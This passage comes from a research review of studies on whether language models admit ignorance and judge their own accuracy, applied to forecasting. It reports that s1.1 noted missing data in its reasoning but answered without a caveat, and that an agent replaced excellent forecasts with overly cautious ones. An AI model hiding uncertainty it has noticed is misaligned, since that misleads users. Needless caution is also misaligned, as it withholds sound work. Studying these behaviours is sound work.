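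The best-known result concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill had an average recall of 46%, against 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 had 43%, against 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The reported average drop of 24% is the mean of these two gaps in percentage points. Two pairs are weak evidence for a claim about reasoning models in general. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, scored 66%, close to the 69% of the company's GPT-4o. In a third family of models, Tülu 3, the stage of training that rewards verifiably correct answers lowered recall by only one or two points.

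Models often admit ignorance in their reasoning but not in their final answer. In one problem, s1.1 had to work out how fast the top of a sliding ladder was moving, but the researchers had deleted the ladder's length and speed. The model noted several times in its reasoning that the length was missing. It tried five metres, then six, then looked for a length that would fit one of the four options, and answered 6√2 without a caveat. There is also evidence that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is unsolvable. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, recall rose but precision fell, partly because s1.1's training encourages it to keep doubting itself. A user who looks for admissions in the reasoning behind a forecast should expect the same trade-off.

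Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems but did not improve its recall and sometimes lowered it. Similarly, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests models on instructions for robots, finds that the more recent GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher levels of reasoning effort. Different training may prevent this loss. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding economical reasoning during training makes models better at abstaining when a task leaves out something they need.

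Instructions also affect how often models admit ignorance. Kirichenko and colleagues used a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every question) to tell models to say "I don't know" instead of guessing when a question was unanswerable. Recall rose, with little loss of precision. Anyone who measures how well admissions flag bad forecasts would have to keep using the same prompt afterwards, because a different one could change how often the model says it doesn't know.

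### Newer models

Results for models released since AbstentionBench are less complete. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists scores for three leading models from late 2025 on three AbstentionBench datasets (*Abstention on AbstentionBench BB Known Unk*, *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* and *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*). These figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than the original study's.

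| Recall on | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Unknowns | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| FreshQA (stale answers) | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |
| UMWP (unanswerable maths problems) | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |

Known Unknowns, in the first row, has only 23 unanswerable questions, so GPT-5.2's score corresponds to missing one. The low scores on FreshQA may come from outdated labels rather than failures to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled a FreshQA question unanswerable if its answer changed between late October and mid-December 2024, after the models they tested had finished training. If the later evaluation kept those labels, a model with training data from 2025 could know the new answer and lose marks for giving it. The maths problems don't go out of date, and all three models still answered about a third of those they should have declined.

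The most recent evidence comes from *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science in which models may abstain. It presents each question in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Even when the right answer was available, abstention rates ranged from 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for Astra, a newer OpenAI model. The Claude models abstained on 36–49% of these questions and the Gemini models on about 6%. Replacing the right answer raised abstention rates by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for only two of the eight models.

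One of those two was Astra, whose abstention rate rose by 11.1 points to 74.1%. If half the questions in a test had their right answer removed, only about 54% of Astra's abstentions would fall on that half, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Some of its other abstentions may have been justified, since a model can fail to know the right answer even when it is among the options. Even so, differences this large between models on the same questions must come mostly from the models' habits. An "I don't know" from a model that almost never says it could be much more informative than one from Astra, so a user would have to learn each model's habits separately.

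### Telling an ambiguous question from a knowledge gap

It helps to know why a model is unsure, because an ambiguous question needs clarifying, while a knowledge gap calls for a search. Asking the model may not reveal the reason. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, had five models write tasks that they expected to find feasible or infeasible, and then attempt them. At best, a model's judgment when attempting a task matched its earlier one, including the reason, 80% of the time. For three of the models, including GPT-4o, the most common confusion was between a lack of context and a limit on their abilities. A forecasting model that made this mistake might report that it cannot predict council votes when it only needed to know which council the user meant.

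Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, look for the cause in how a model's answers disagree. They ask the same question ten times and measure how widely the answers spread with the entropy

U = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

where P(v) is the share of the ten answers that give v. Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero. Questions above a threshold of 0.89 go on to the next step. With logarithms to base 2, a 6–4 split between two answers scores 0.97 and passes, but a 7–3 split scores 0.88 and does not. A second model then reads all ten answers and decides whether the disagreement comes from an ambiguous question, missing knowledge, or both.

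One example question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Arthur Meighen and added that he took office in July, while others named Robert Borden and added that he served until July. The model had the facts, and its answers differed only in the interpretation of "in 1920", so the disagreement came from the question's ambiguity.

Nan and colleagues could not score the diagnoses directly, because no reliable labels exist for why a model is uncertain. They rewrote each question to make it clearer, asked it ten more times and measured how far the entropy fell. The entropy should fall most where ambiguity caused the uncertainty.

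| Model and questions | Ambiguous question | Both | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AmbigQA | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5, AmbigQA | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenBookQA | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5, OpenBookQA | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The order is right in every row, and it stayed the same when Llama 3 8B diagnosed its own answers. But the differences are modest. Clarification removed between a quarter and a half of the entropy even for knowledge gaps, where Nan and colleagues write that it has little effect. For GPT-3.5 on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the two diagnoses differed by only four points. The method seems to pick up a real tendency, but a single diagnosis could easily be wrong.

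The second model also names the missing fact when it finds a knowledge gap, and this looks more useful. Nan and colleagues searched the web for the facts it named and gave the results to the original model along with the question. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72% on difficult physics questions that it had answered inconsistently. They did not compare this method with searching for the question itself, so some of the gain might have come from any relevant search. Smaller models gained much less, and many of the remaining errors came from faulty calculation.

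If a model gave ten forecasts, some near 90% and others near 55%, the method could show whether they differed because the model read "approve" in two ways or because the evidence about the vote conflicted. But the method cannot detect an ambiguity if the model interprets the question the same way every time. If it takes "approve" to mean a committee's recommendation in all ten forecasts, the answers agree, so the entropy is low and the question never reaches the second model.

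### When the right answer is to decline the future

Many of these tests count questions about the future as unanswerable. Of the unknown questions that Amayuelas and colleagues collected, 659 (19%) belong to a category called Future Unknown, and they give "Which year will the next financial crisis occur?" as a typical question without a definitive answer. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, 15 were about the future, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. AbstentionBench excludes SelfAware but includes the Future Unknown category and BIG-Bench's Known Unknowns, which covers future events and unsolved problems.

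The question about the 2050 Olympics comes from Future Unknown. Kirichenko and colleagues present Qwen 2.5 32B's reply as an example of appropriate abstention. The reply was that the International Olympic Committee had not yet chosen a host and that the user should watch for announcements. That is true, but a forecaster could do better, because 2050 is a Winter Games year and most of the probability belongs to a fairly short list of countries with suitable mountains. Kirichenko and colleagues left out questions about counterfactual history because they weren't sure that declining was better than speculating. They kept questions about the future, although the same doubt applies to them.

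A model that does well on these questions may still be willing to forecast. The questions are open-ended, and a model that declines to name the host of the 2050 Games may still give a probability when asked whether France will host them. The judge would probably also count "France, perhaps 15%, but nobody can know yet" as an abstention. Still, a developer who trained a model to score well on these questions would be rewarding it for declining to answer because a question is about the future.

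These tests give no credit for distinguishing one future event from another. A model gets a perfect score on the future questions by admitting ignorance on all of them. Even if it also gave a probability each time, its admissions would not show which forecasts to distrust, because every forecast would come with one. In SelfAware and the collection by Amayuelas and colleagues, the answerable questions come from sets of factual questions with recorded answers, so a model could score well on the future questions by detecting little more than the word "will". Experiments with events that nobody can predict address the problem more directly.

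The other types of question carry over better to forecasting. A forecaster needs to notice stale facts, false premises and unclear wording reliably, and the low recall on false premises is a reason to worry that models may be unaware of such problems. But noticing a problem often improves the forecast. If a model points out that the council has withdrawn the tram plan and puts the chance of approval near zero, the judge would count the correction as an abstention. That would mark a sound forecast as one to distrust, while the 80% forecast from a model that missed the withdrawal would go unmarked.

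## Tests of whether models can tell what they will get right

When the answers to a set of questions are known, researchers can ask a model whether it will get each one right, mark its answers, and compare the results with its predictions. This checks the predictions against the model's own errors. Labels that sort questions into answerable and unanswerable are the same for every model, so they don't identify the many answerable questions that a particular model gets wrong.

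Psychologists call the ability to monitor one's own thinking metacognition, and researchers disagree about whether language models have it. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites some studies that found behaviour resembling it and others that found that models are far from giving useful confidence judgements. Researchers disagree partly because the field has no agreed definition of metacognition.

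### P(True) and P(IK)

Two measures from Anthropic have shaped much of the later work. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, showed it the answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. P(IK) is closer to an admission of ignorance because it concerns the question rather than a particular answer.

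P(True) worked fairly well for the largest model tested, which had 52 billion parameters, once the prompt included worked examples. Without examples, the values were poorly calibrated and mostly lay near 50%. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped on short-answer tasks.

The model had to be trained to produce P(IK). The researchers generated 30 answers to each trivia question. A question with 20 right answers went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. On other kinds of task, it was often poorly calibrated. In LAMBADA, a test of completing stories, P(IK) was low for nearly every item. The AUROC was 0.606 and the Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. On arithmetic,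 the AUROC was higher, at 0.928, but the Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training that included arithmetic. P(IK) was therefore much better for ranking the arithmetic questions than as a probability, though a user with some marked answers could have corrected the probabilities.

P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised it from 18% to 78%. A flag for a knowledge gap should likewise disappear once a search has found the missing fact.

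A model could do well on these tests by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with the same design but different training data, using only the trivia questions that just one of them got right.

| | Only model A was right (650 questions) | Only model B was right (826 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
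| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right, but only by five to seven points. So P(IK) partly reflected what the particular model knew, but much of it may have reflected how hard the questions were in general.

### One scale of difficulty for many models

Moran and Whiting (2026) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, contracts, two levels of competition mathematics, and scientific programming. Before attempting a question, each model replied yes or no when asked whether it could answer correctly without help such as a background passage or a worked solution. The researchers then marked its attempts.

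Two models can rank questions identically by difficulty and still give different replies, because one answers yes more readily. If one answers yes to the 80 easiest of 100 questions and the other only to the 50 easiest, the ordinary correlation between their replies is 0.5. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which equals 1 in this example. It assumes that a model answers yes when a hidden continuous signal crosses that model's own threshold. They then looked for common factors behind the correlations among all the models.

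A single factor accounted for 55% of the variation in the hidden signals on SQuAD, the general-knowledge set, and 48% on MMLU-Pro, the academic one. Models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. A model that said yes often on one benchmark tended to do so on others, and the Gemini models were the most consistently overconfident. The evidence for a single factor is weaker on contracts, mathematics and programming. On contracts, the two largest factors were nearly equal, at 36% and 31%. On mathematics and programming, the data violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

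The researchers next tested whether models got right the questions they were confident about. They scored each question on the main confidence factor and the main performance factor, then correlated the two scores. They did this first for all questions and then only for contested ones, where between 10% and 90% of models had said yes and between 10% and 90% had been right.

| Benchmark | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
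|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench (contracts) | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Most of the correlation came from questions on which nearly all models agreed. Removing these questions, the easiest and hardest, was bound to lower the correlation somewhat because it narrows the range of scores. If it halved the spread of the confidence scores and changed nothing else, the SQuAD correlation would fall to about 0.34. Cutting the spread to a third would explain the whole drop on SQuAD, but not why the correlation disappeared on MATH. In one MATH test, however, the correlation barely fell, from 0.36 to 0.34. In that test, Moran and Whiting told models that they had solved a problem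 with the worked steps in view, and asked whether they could have solved it without the steps.

### Choosing between two models

Even if models share a scale of difficulty, a model's replies about whether it will get a question right may also reflect its own strengths. Suppose model A can answer questions about football but not opera, and model B can do the reverse. If their replies reflected these strengths, A would answer yes only to the football questions and B only to the opera questions, so a user could send each question to the right model. But if both answer yes for famous matches and famous operas and no for obscure ones, their replies are identical and don't help the user choose between them.

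Moran and Whiting measure this with what they call pairwise calibration. For each question, they score confidence as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and results as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, then subtract B's scores from A's. They measure how well the two differences agree across questions using Kendall's τ-b, a rank correlation that allows for ties and runs from −1 to 1. In the example, self-knowledge would give a τ of 1. The observed averages were 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH.

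Even these small values of τ can arise without self-knowledge. If a weak model never says yes and never gets anything right, and a stronger one says yes to the easier questions, the differences between them are just the stronger model's own replies and results. τ is then positive even if the stronger model is judging only how hard the questions are in general. When Moran and Whiting compared models of similar accuracy, the signal disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

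The MATH result came from pairs in which one model had reasoning training and the other did not. The reasoning models had often solved the problem while considering whether they could. When both models had reasoning training, the signal was not statistically significant. A forecaster cannot use this method, because reasoning cannot determine the result of a council vote that has not taken place.

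Moran and Whiting also picked a typical model for each benchmark, asked it the yes/no question 20 times, and used the share of yes replies to predict whether it would answer correctly. They compared this with the average reply of all the models and with two simple statistical predictors. One used features of the question's wording, such as its length. The other also used features of the model's written reasoning about its ability, including counts of words like "maybe", "wait" and "guess". The table gives the AUROC of each.

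| Model and benchmark | Own replies | All models' replies | Question wording | Question and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SQuAD | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, SQuAD | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| Gemini Flash, LegalBench | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1, Omni-MATH | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
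| Llama 3.1 70B, SciCode | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |

The average of all the models predicted a model's results better than its own replies did, except for a near tie on MMLU-Pro. On MMLU-Pro and MATH, GPT-4o's self-assessment was no better than a prediction from the wording of the question. Adding its reasoning raised the AUROC by about 0.07 on both, so the reasoning contained some information that the yes-or-no reply left out. This is mildly encouraging for the use of written admissions of ignorance as a flag. But the predictor was trained on answers marked right or wrong, and it did about as well as chance when Moran and Whiting trained it on calculation and tested it on factual recall, or the reverse. A similar predictor for forecasts would probably have to be trained on forecasts whose outcomes are known.

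A yes/no reply also doesn't distinguish 55% confidence from 95%, so the pairwise test could miss some self-knowledge. The results are better evidence against a strong effect in these tasks than against a weak one.

### Whether a shared signal is enough for forecasting

A person using a forecast may not care whether the question is hard for one model or for all of them. The formula for the value of a flag does not involve other models. If every model forecasts takeovers of small companies badly and admits ignorance about them, the admissions are useful whichever model she uses. She could also take the flag from a cheaper model, or ask several models and count the admissions.

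A signal of this kind works best where it is least needed. Models agree most about the easiest and hardest questions. In forecasting, the easy questions are mostly those with a nearly certain answer, and a forecast of 2% or 98% already reflects that. The signal could add more to forecasts in between, such as those at 70%. The contested questions are the closest equivalent in these tests, and on them the link between confidence and success was weak or absent.

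A shared signal would also miss gaps that only some models have. If the council withdrew the tram plan in May, training data that runs to June may include the withdrawal, but data that ends in January cannot. The signal would rate the question equally easy for both models, although only the older model's forecast needs a flag. General difficulty might therefore help to mark whole classes of question, such as small takeovers, but it is unlikely to reveal that a particular model lacks a decisive fact.

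### Predicting success at a task

Models can also give a percentage instead of a yes or no. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks at the first attempt. The instructions warned that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. Larger and newer models generally did no better, except in the Claude family, where they were less overconfident and ranked the tasks more accurately. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning in this test so that they couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances.

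They then tested whether models become more cautious after failing. Each model was offered nine programming contracts in a row and could decline any of them. It earned one dollar for a correct program and lost one dollar for an incorrect one. The model could do half of the tasks on average, so accepting every contract would earn nothing, while accepting only those it could complete would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Before each decision, the model could see the results of its earlier contracts.

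Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more contracts, and its profits rose. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half of those offered. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Every model remained overconfident, although each had failed about half of the similar tasks it had already seen. The models' decisions were close to rational given the probabilities they stated, so their losses came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

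Sonnet earned more because it became more selective, but its ranking of the tasks did not improve. A stricter threshold can raise earnings even when the ranking stays the same. A model that accepts 70% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't earns 20 cents per contract on average. If it kept the same ranking but lowered its threshold until it accepted every task, it would earn nothing. Users can make a similar correction to forecasts themselves by recalibrating them. A useful flag therefore has to improve the ranking, and experience of failure mostly did little to help with that.

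The contracts were also an easy test in one respect, because Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 tasks that all their original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. With no tasks that only some of the models had solved, this is the kind of set on which a sense of general difficulty should work best.

The last experiment gave models 499 longer tasks, which involved fixing faults in existing software with up to 70 tool calls. After every call, the model estimated its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, so at first they got better at ranking tasks by their chance of success, but this ability later fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI models got better at ranking as they worked, but only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.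 The reasoning models did no better than the others.

A model researching a forecast also works in steps, and it might grow more confident with each article it reads, even if none of them is relevant to the outcome. Admissions of ignorance would then become rarer during the search without the forecast becoming more reliable. Results from programming tasks alone can't show whether this happens, but a researcher could test it by recording the forecast and any admission after every search. The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may behave differently.

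### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training can reduce this kind of overconfidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, had two models answer each question several times and measured how many answers agreed. They worked out how often answers with that much agreement were right, and trained each model to state that figure as its confidence. For GPT-4.1 mini on school mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The gains were smaller in fields outside the training data, such as medicine and law. Accuracy on the questions stayed about the same overall.

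Steyvers and colleagues also asked models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on either these choices or confidence percentages alone did not reliably improve the other, but training on both gave broader gains. A developer who improves a model's probabilities therefore cannot assume that its admissions of ignorance will also improve.

Their training relied on agreement among a model's answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models on accuracy itself and found that the models often learned to track agreement anyway. Each model had to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability it would give to the correct option. The researchers compared the predictions with that probability, which they call accuracy, and with the model's output consistency,

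consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives them. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong.

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out of the training data. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as a number, while the trained estimate came directly from a component added to the network.

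On medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated less strongly with accuracy (0.81) than with consistency (0.94). The largest errors in predicted accuracy came on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It got almost none of these right, yet its predicted accuracy was often high and never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing. On arithmetic questions, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical ones came from separate specialties. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence followed accuracy more closely when the questions were similar to the training data and consistency more closely when they were less similar.

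Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned two ways to predict whether they would be right. On questions close to the training data, a model learns how often it is right on particular topics, much as an outside observer could by watching it answer. On other questions, it uses how concentrated its answers are, a signal available for any question. The second skill appeared earlier in training and transferred better.

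This would explain why consistent errors are so hard to catch. A model's training text contains both true and false statements, and the model may learn a false one just as firmly as a true one. Its answers would then be equally concentrated in either case, so the concentration would not reveal the error. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model may be unable to detect such errors from its internal signals. Their experiments support this for small models answering without reasoning, but do not rule out that some internal signal could work.

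In the tram example, a model may have learned from many reports that the plan was popular and none that the council withdrew it. It could give 80% in ten separate attempts, but that consistency wouldn't show that the forecast was sound. Asking a second model helps only if that model has different gaps in its knowledge. Moran and Whiting found that a single factor accounted for about 68% of the variation in which SQuAD questions models got right, so models often fail on the same questions, although they may give different wrong answers.

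### Why a forecast is harder to mark

Each question in these tests already had an answer, or the researchers could run a program and see whether it worked, so none of the tasks involved an open future event. For a future event with a yes/no outcome, the equivalent of P(IK) is often the forecast itself. If a model gives the tram line an 80% chance and predicts "yes", its chance of being right is also 80%. Even a perfect estimate of its own success would then add nothing to the forecast, and an admission of ignorance is useful only if it adds something.

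It is also harder to teach a model to make useful admissions of ignorance about forecasts than about trivia. Kadavath and colleagues could generate 30 answers to a trivia question and mark every one, which gave them a fairly precise measure of how often the model was right. A developer who generated 30 forecasts of one council vote would have only one outcome to score them against. If the council rejected a plan that the model had given an 80% chance of passing, training on that result alone would teach the model to doubt sound forecasts as well as bad ones. The developer would need many resolved questions of a similar kind to tell the two apart.

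## Model forecasts scored against what happened

Several benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of model forecasts about events whose outcomes are known. Nearly all require a number on every question and don't record admissions of ignorance, so they can't directly show whether such admissions identify the forecasts to distrust. They do show how often models are confident and wrong, and a few researchers have also studied the reasoning behind the forecasts. Some of the most alarming results depend on how the researchers read or scored the numbers.

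### KalshiBench and the meaning of a confidence

For KalshiBench, published in December 2025, Lukas Nel gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, along with the rules for resolving them. All the questions resolved in October or November 2025, and about 40% of the events happened. Nel reported expected calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. According to his calibration table, GPT-5.2 was right only 33.7% of the time when its confidence was above 90%. Nel concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse and that four of the five models did worse than always forecasting the base rate.

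His other tables contradict much of this. The prompt asked for a yes or no answer, followed by the model's confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". But it also said that a model with 70% confidence should be correct about 70% of the time, which suggests the number should be confidence in whichever answer the model gave. A model that put the chance of a council approving a tram line at 10% could therefore write "no, 10" under the first reading or "no, 90" under the second.

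GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, yet 299 of its 300 numbers were 50% or higher. It evidently reported confidence in its own answer, but the calibration table was calculated as if every number were the probability of "yes". Multiplying each group's accuracy in that table by the group's size confirms the mix-up, because the total is 121 "correct" forecasts, which is the number of events that happened, while GPT-5.2 actually gave 196 correct answers. Nel's separate table on overconfidence counts wrong answers and shows an error rate of 27.7% above 90% confidence, compared with the 66% implied by the calibration table.

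The other models seem to have mixed the two readings. The counts and the gaps in this table are recalculated from Nel's published figures.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Numbers of 50% or more | Published ECE | Average confidence | Correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points |
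| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points |

The average confidences are usable because Nel appears to have converted low numbers, counting 10% for "yes" as 90% for "no", which gives the model's confidence in its answer on either reading of the prompt. GPT-5.2's calibration error can't be smaller than the gap of 0.148, and it should be close to that because the published error rates suggest overconfidence at every level. Its published Brier score is 0.433, but an estimate from the same tables, reading each number as confidence in the answer, is about 0.25. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.24. Claude and DeepSeek both scored about 0.22 on the same estimate, so the claim that only one model beat the base rate is probably wrong too,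 although 300 questions are too few to be sure about differences this small.

GPT-5.2's confidence averaged 80%, but its accuracy was 65%, on questions where answering "no" every time would have been right 60% of the time. Its confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. It was wrong on 34.7% of all questions, 30.3% of those where its confidence exceeded 70%, and 27.7% of those where it exceeded 90%. Qwen3's error rate was between 32% and 33% at both thresholds, and Kimi-K2's rose from 26% at the lower threshold to 31% at the higher one. Only Claude and DeepSeek were clearly more accurate when they were nearly certain. The other three were hardly more accurate when nearly certain than when moderately confident, which is good evidence that they could not identify which of their answers were likely to be wrong.

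The evidence against extended reasoning is much weaker than it looked. The three models Nel calls reasoning models still have the largest gaps, but they come from different companies and differ from Claude and DeepSeek in many other ways.

At the end of January 2026, the paper's submission record listed only the original version, and no corrected one seems to have appeared since. In September 2026, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cited the paper's result as evidence that leading models are systematically overconfident and mostly do worse than the base rate.

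*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports that on about a quarter of its 287 questions, agents built on eight leading models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, whether or not they could look things up. But well-calibrated forecasts of 75% would also do worse than 50% a quarter of the time, because the event fails to happen that often. The result would be worrying only if the agents had usually been much more confident than 75%.

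### Rationales that look for their own mistakes

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compares the written rationales of several forecasting agents, because a score doesn't show whether a forecaster considered how it might be wrong. The researchers work at FutureSearch, which offers its own forecasting system. Their benchmark, Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), has 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025. For each question, they stored about 10,000 web pages in advance so that agents could research it later without seeing the outcome.

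For each rationale, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked ten forecasting habits by how prominent they were. The list comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting tournaments, and training people in these habits improved their accuracy by 6–12% in a randomised trial. One habit is the pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast was wrong and asks why. The percentages below show how often each habit ranked in the top three on the 1,367 questions that every system completed.

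| Forecaster | Brier score | Pre-mortem | Other perspectives | Wildcards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's system | 0.119 | 37.8% | 20.3% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

Liptay and colleagues conclude that the better forecaster stands out mainly for its awareness of the limits of its knowledge. Schwarz (2026), in *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, adds up the three habits and reports that his company's system focuses on them 61% of the time, compared with 15% for Claude, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Gemini. That sum may count some rationales more than once, because a single rationale can have two of these habits in its top three. The share of the system's rationales with at least one of the habits could be anywhere from 38% to 61%.

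The link between these habits and accuracy may not be causal, as Schwarz acknowledges. FutureSearch's system writes its rationales in a fixed structure, with sections for the strongest arguments on each side, so a judge would naturally find more self-criticism in them. The ordinary agents were told only to give a brief rationale. The ranking is also relative. Searching for information came in the top three for 84–97% of the ordinary agents' rationales but only 38% of FutureSearch's, which left the ordinary agents fewer top-three places for other habits.

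The system's accuracy may also come from other methods that Liptay and colleagues list, including averaging several runs, supplying forecasts on related questions and recalibrating the result. Simply averaging four runs of the ordinary agents gave a score of 0.125, nearly halfway from Claude's to FutureSearch's, and averaging adds no self-criticism to the rationales. The pattern also doesn't hold consistently among the ordinary agents, since GPT-5.4 wrote prominent pre-mortems more often than Gemini and still scored worse.

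Liptay and colleagues also warn that their system may be overfitted to these questions. Epoch AI describes a successor benchmark, BTF-3, with 1,907 questions, and FutureSearch reports that its system leads Claude Opus 4.8 there by 0.010 on the pooled score. A lead on new questions makes it less likely that overfitting fully explains the system's earlier results, but it can't show that pre-mortems produced the lead.

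Even if pre-mortems improve forecasts, they might improve all of them about equally and so not show which ones to distrust. Schwarz gives the example of a question about whether the US Congress would pass a temporary funding bill lasting beyond 21 November. The system forecast 84% and listed three ways it could be wrong, and the bill passed. A user who took the list as a reason to distrust the forecast would have distrusted a good one.

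### Missing facts and consistent errors

Human experts reviewed 130 of the Claude agent's forecasts, chosen because they scored worst or fell furthest behind FutureSearch's system. The experts found significant strategic reasoning errors in only 24 and judged most of the forecasts high quality. One kind of error they identified was too much caution, where the agent reached an excellent forecast and then replaced it with a more conservative one.

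One of the real errors was a forecast about a Brazilian bill on recycling and reuse. The lower house had repeatedly scheduled the bill without voting on it, and the agent gave it a 30% chance of approval by the end of the year. Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit COP30, which gave the government a strong reason to pass the bill. Neither the agent's 17 searches nor its rationale mentioned the summit or the climate. The house approved the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

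The agent did not notice that it was missing information about the summit, but finding out about it in a second run moved the forecast by only five points, to 35%. Most of the error therefore lay in how the agent weighed what it knew. An admission such as "I may have missed a political deadline" would have been accurate in the first run, but it would not have helped in the second, when the agent already knew about the summit.

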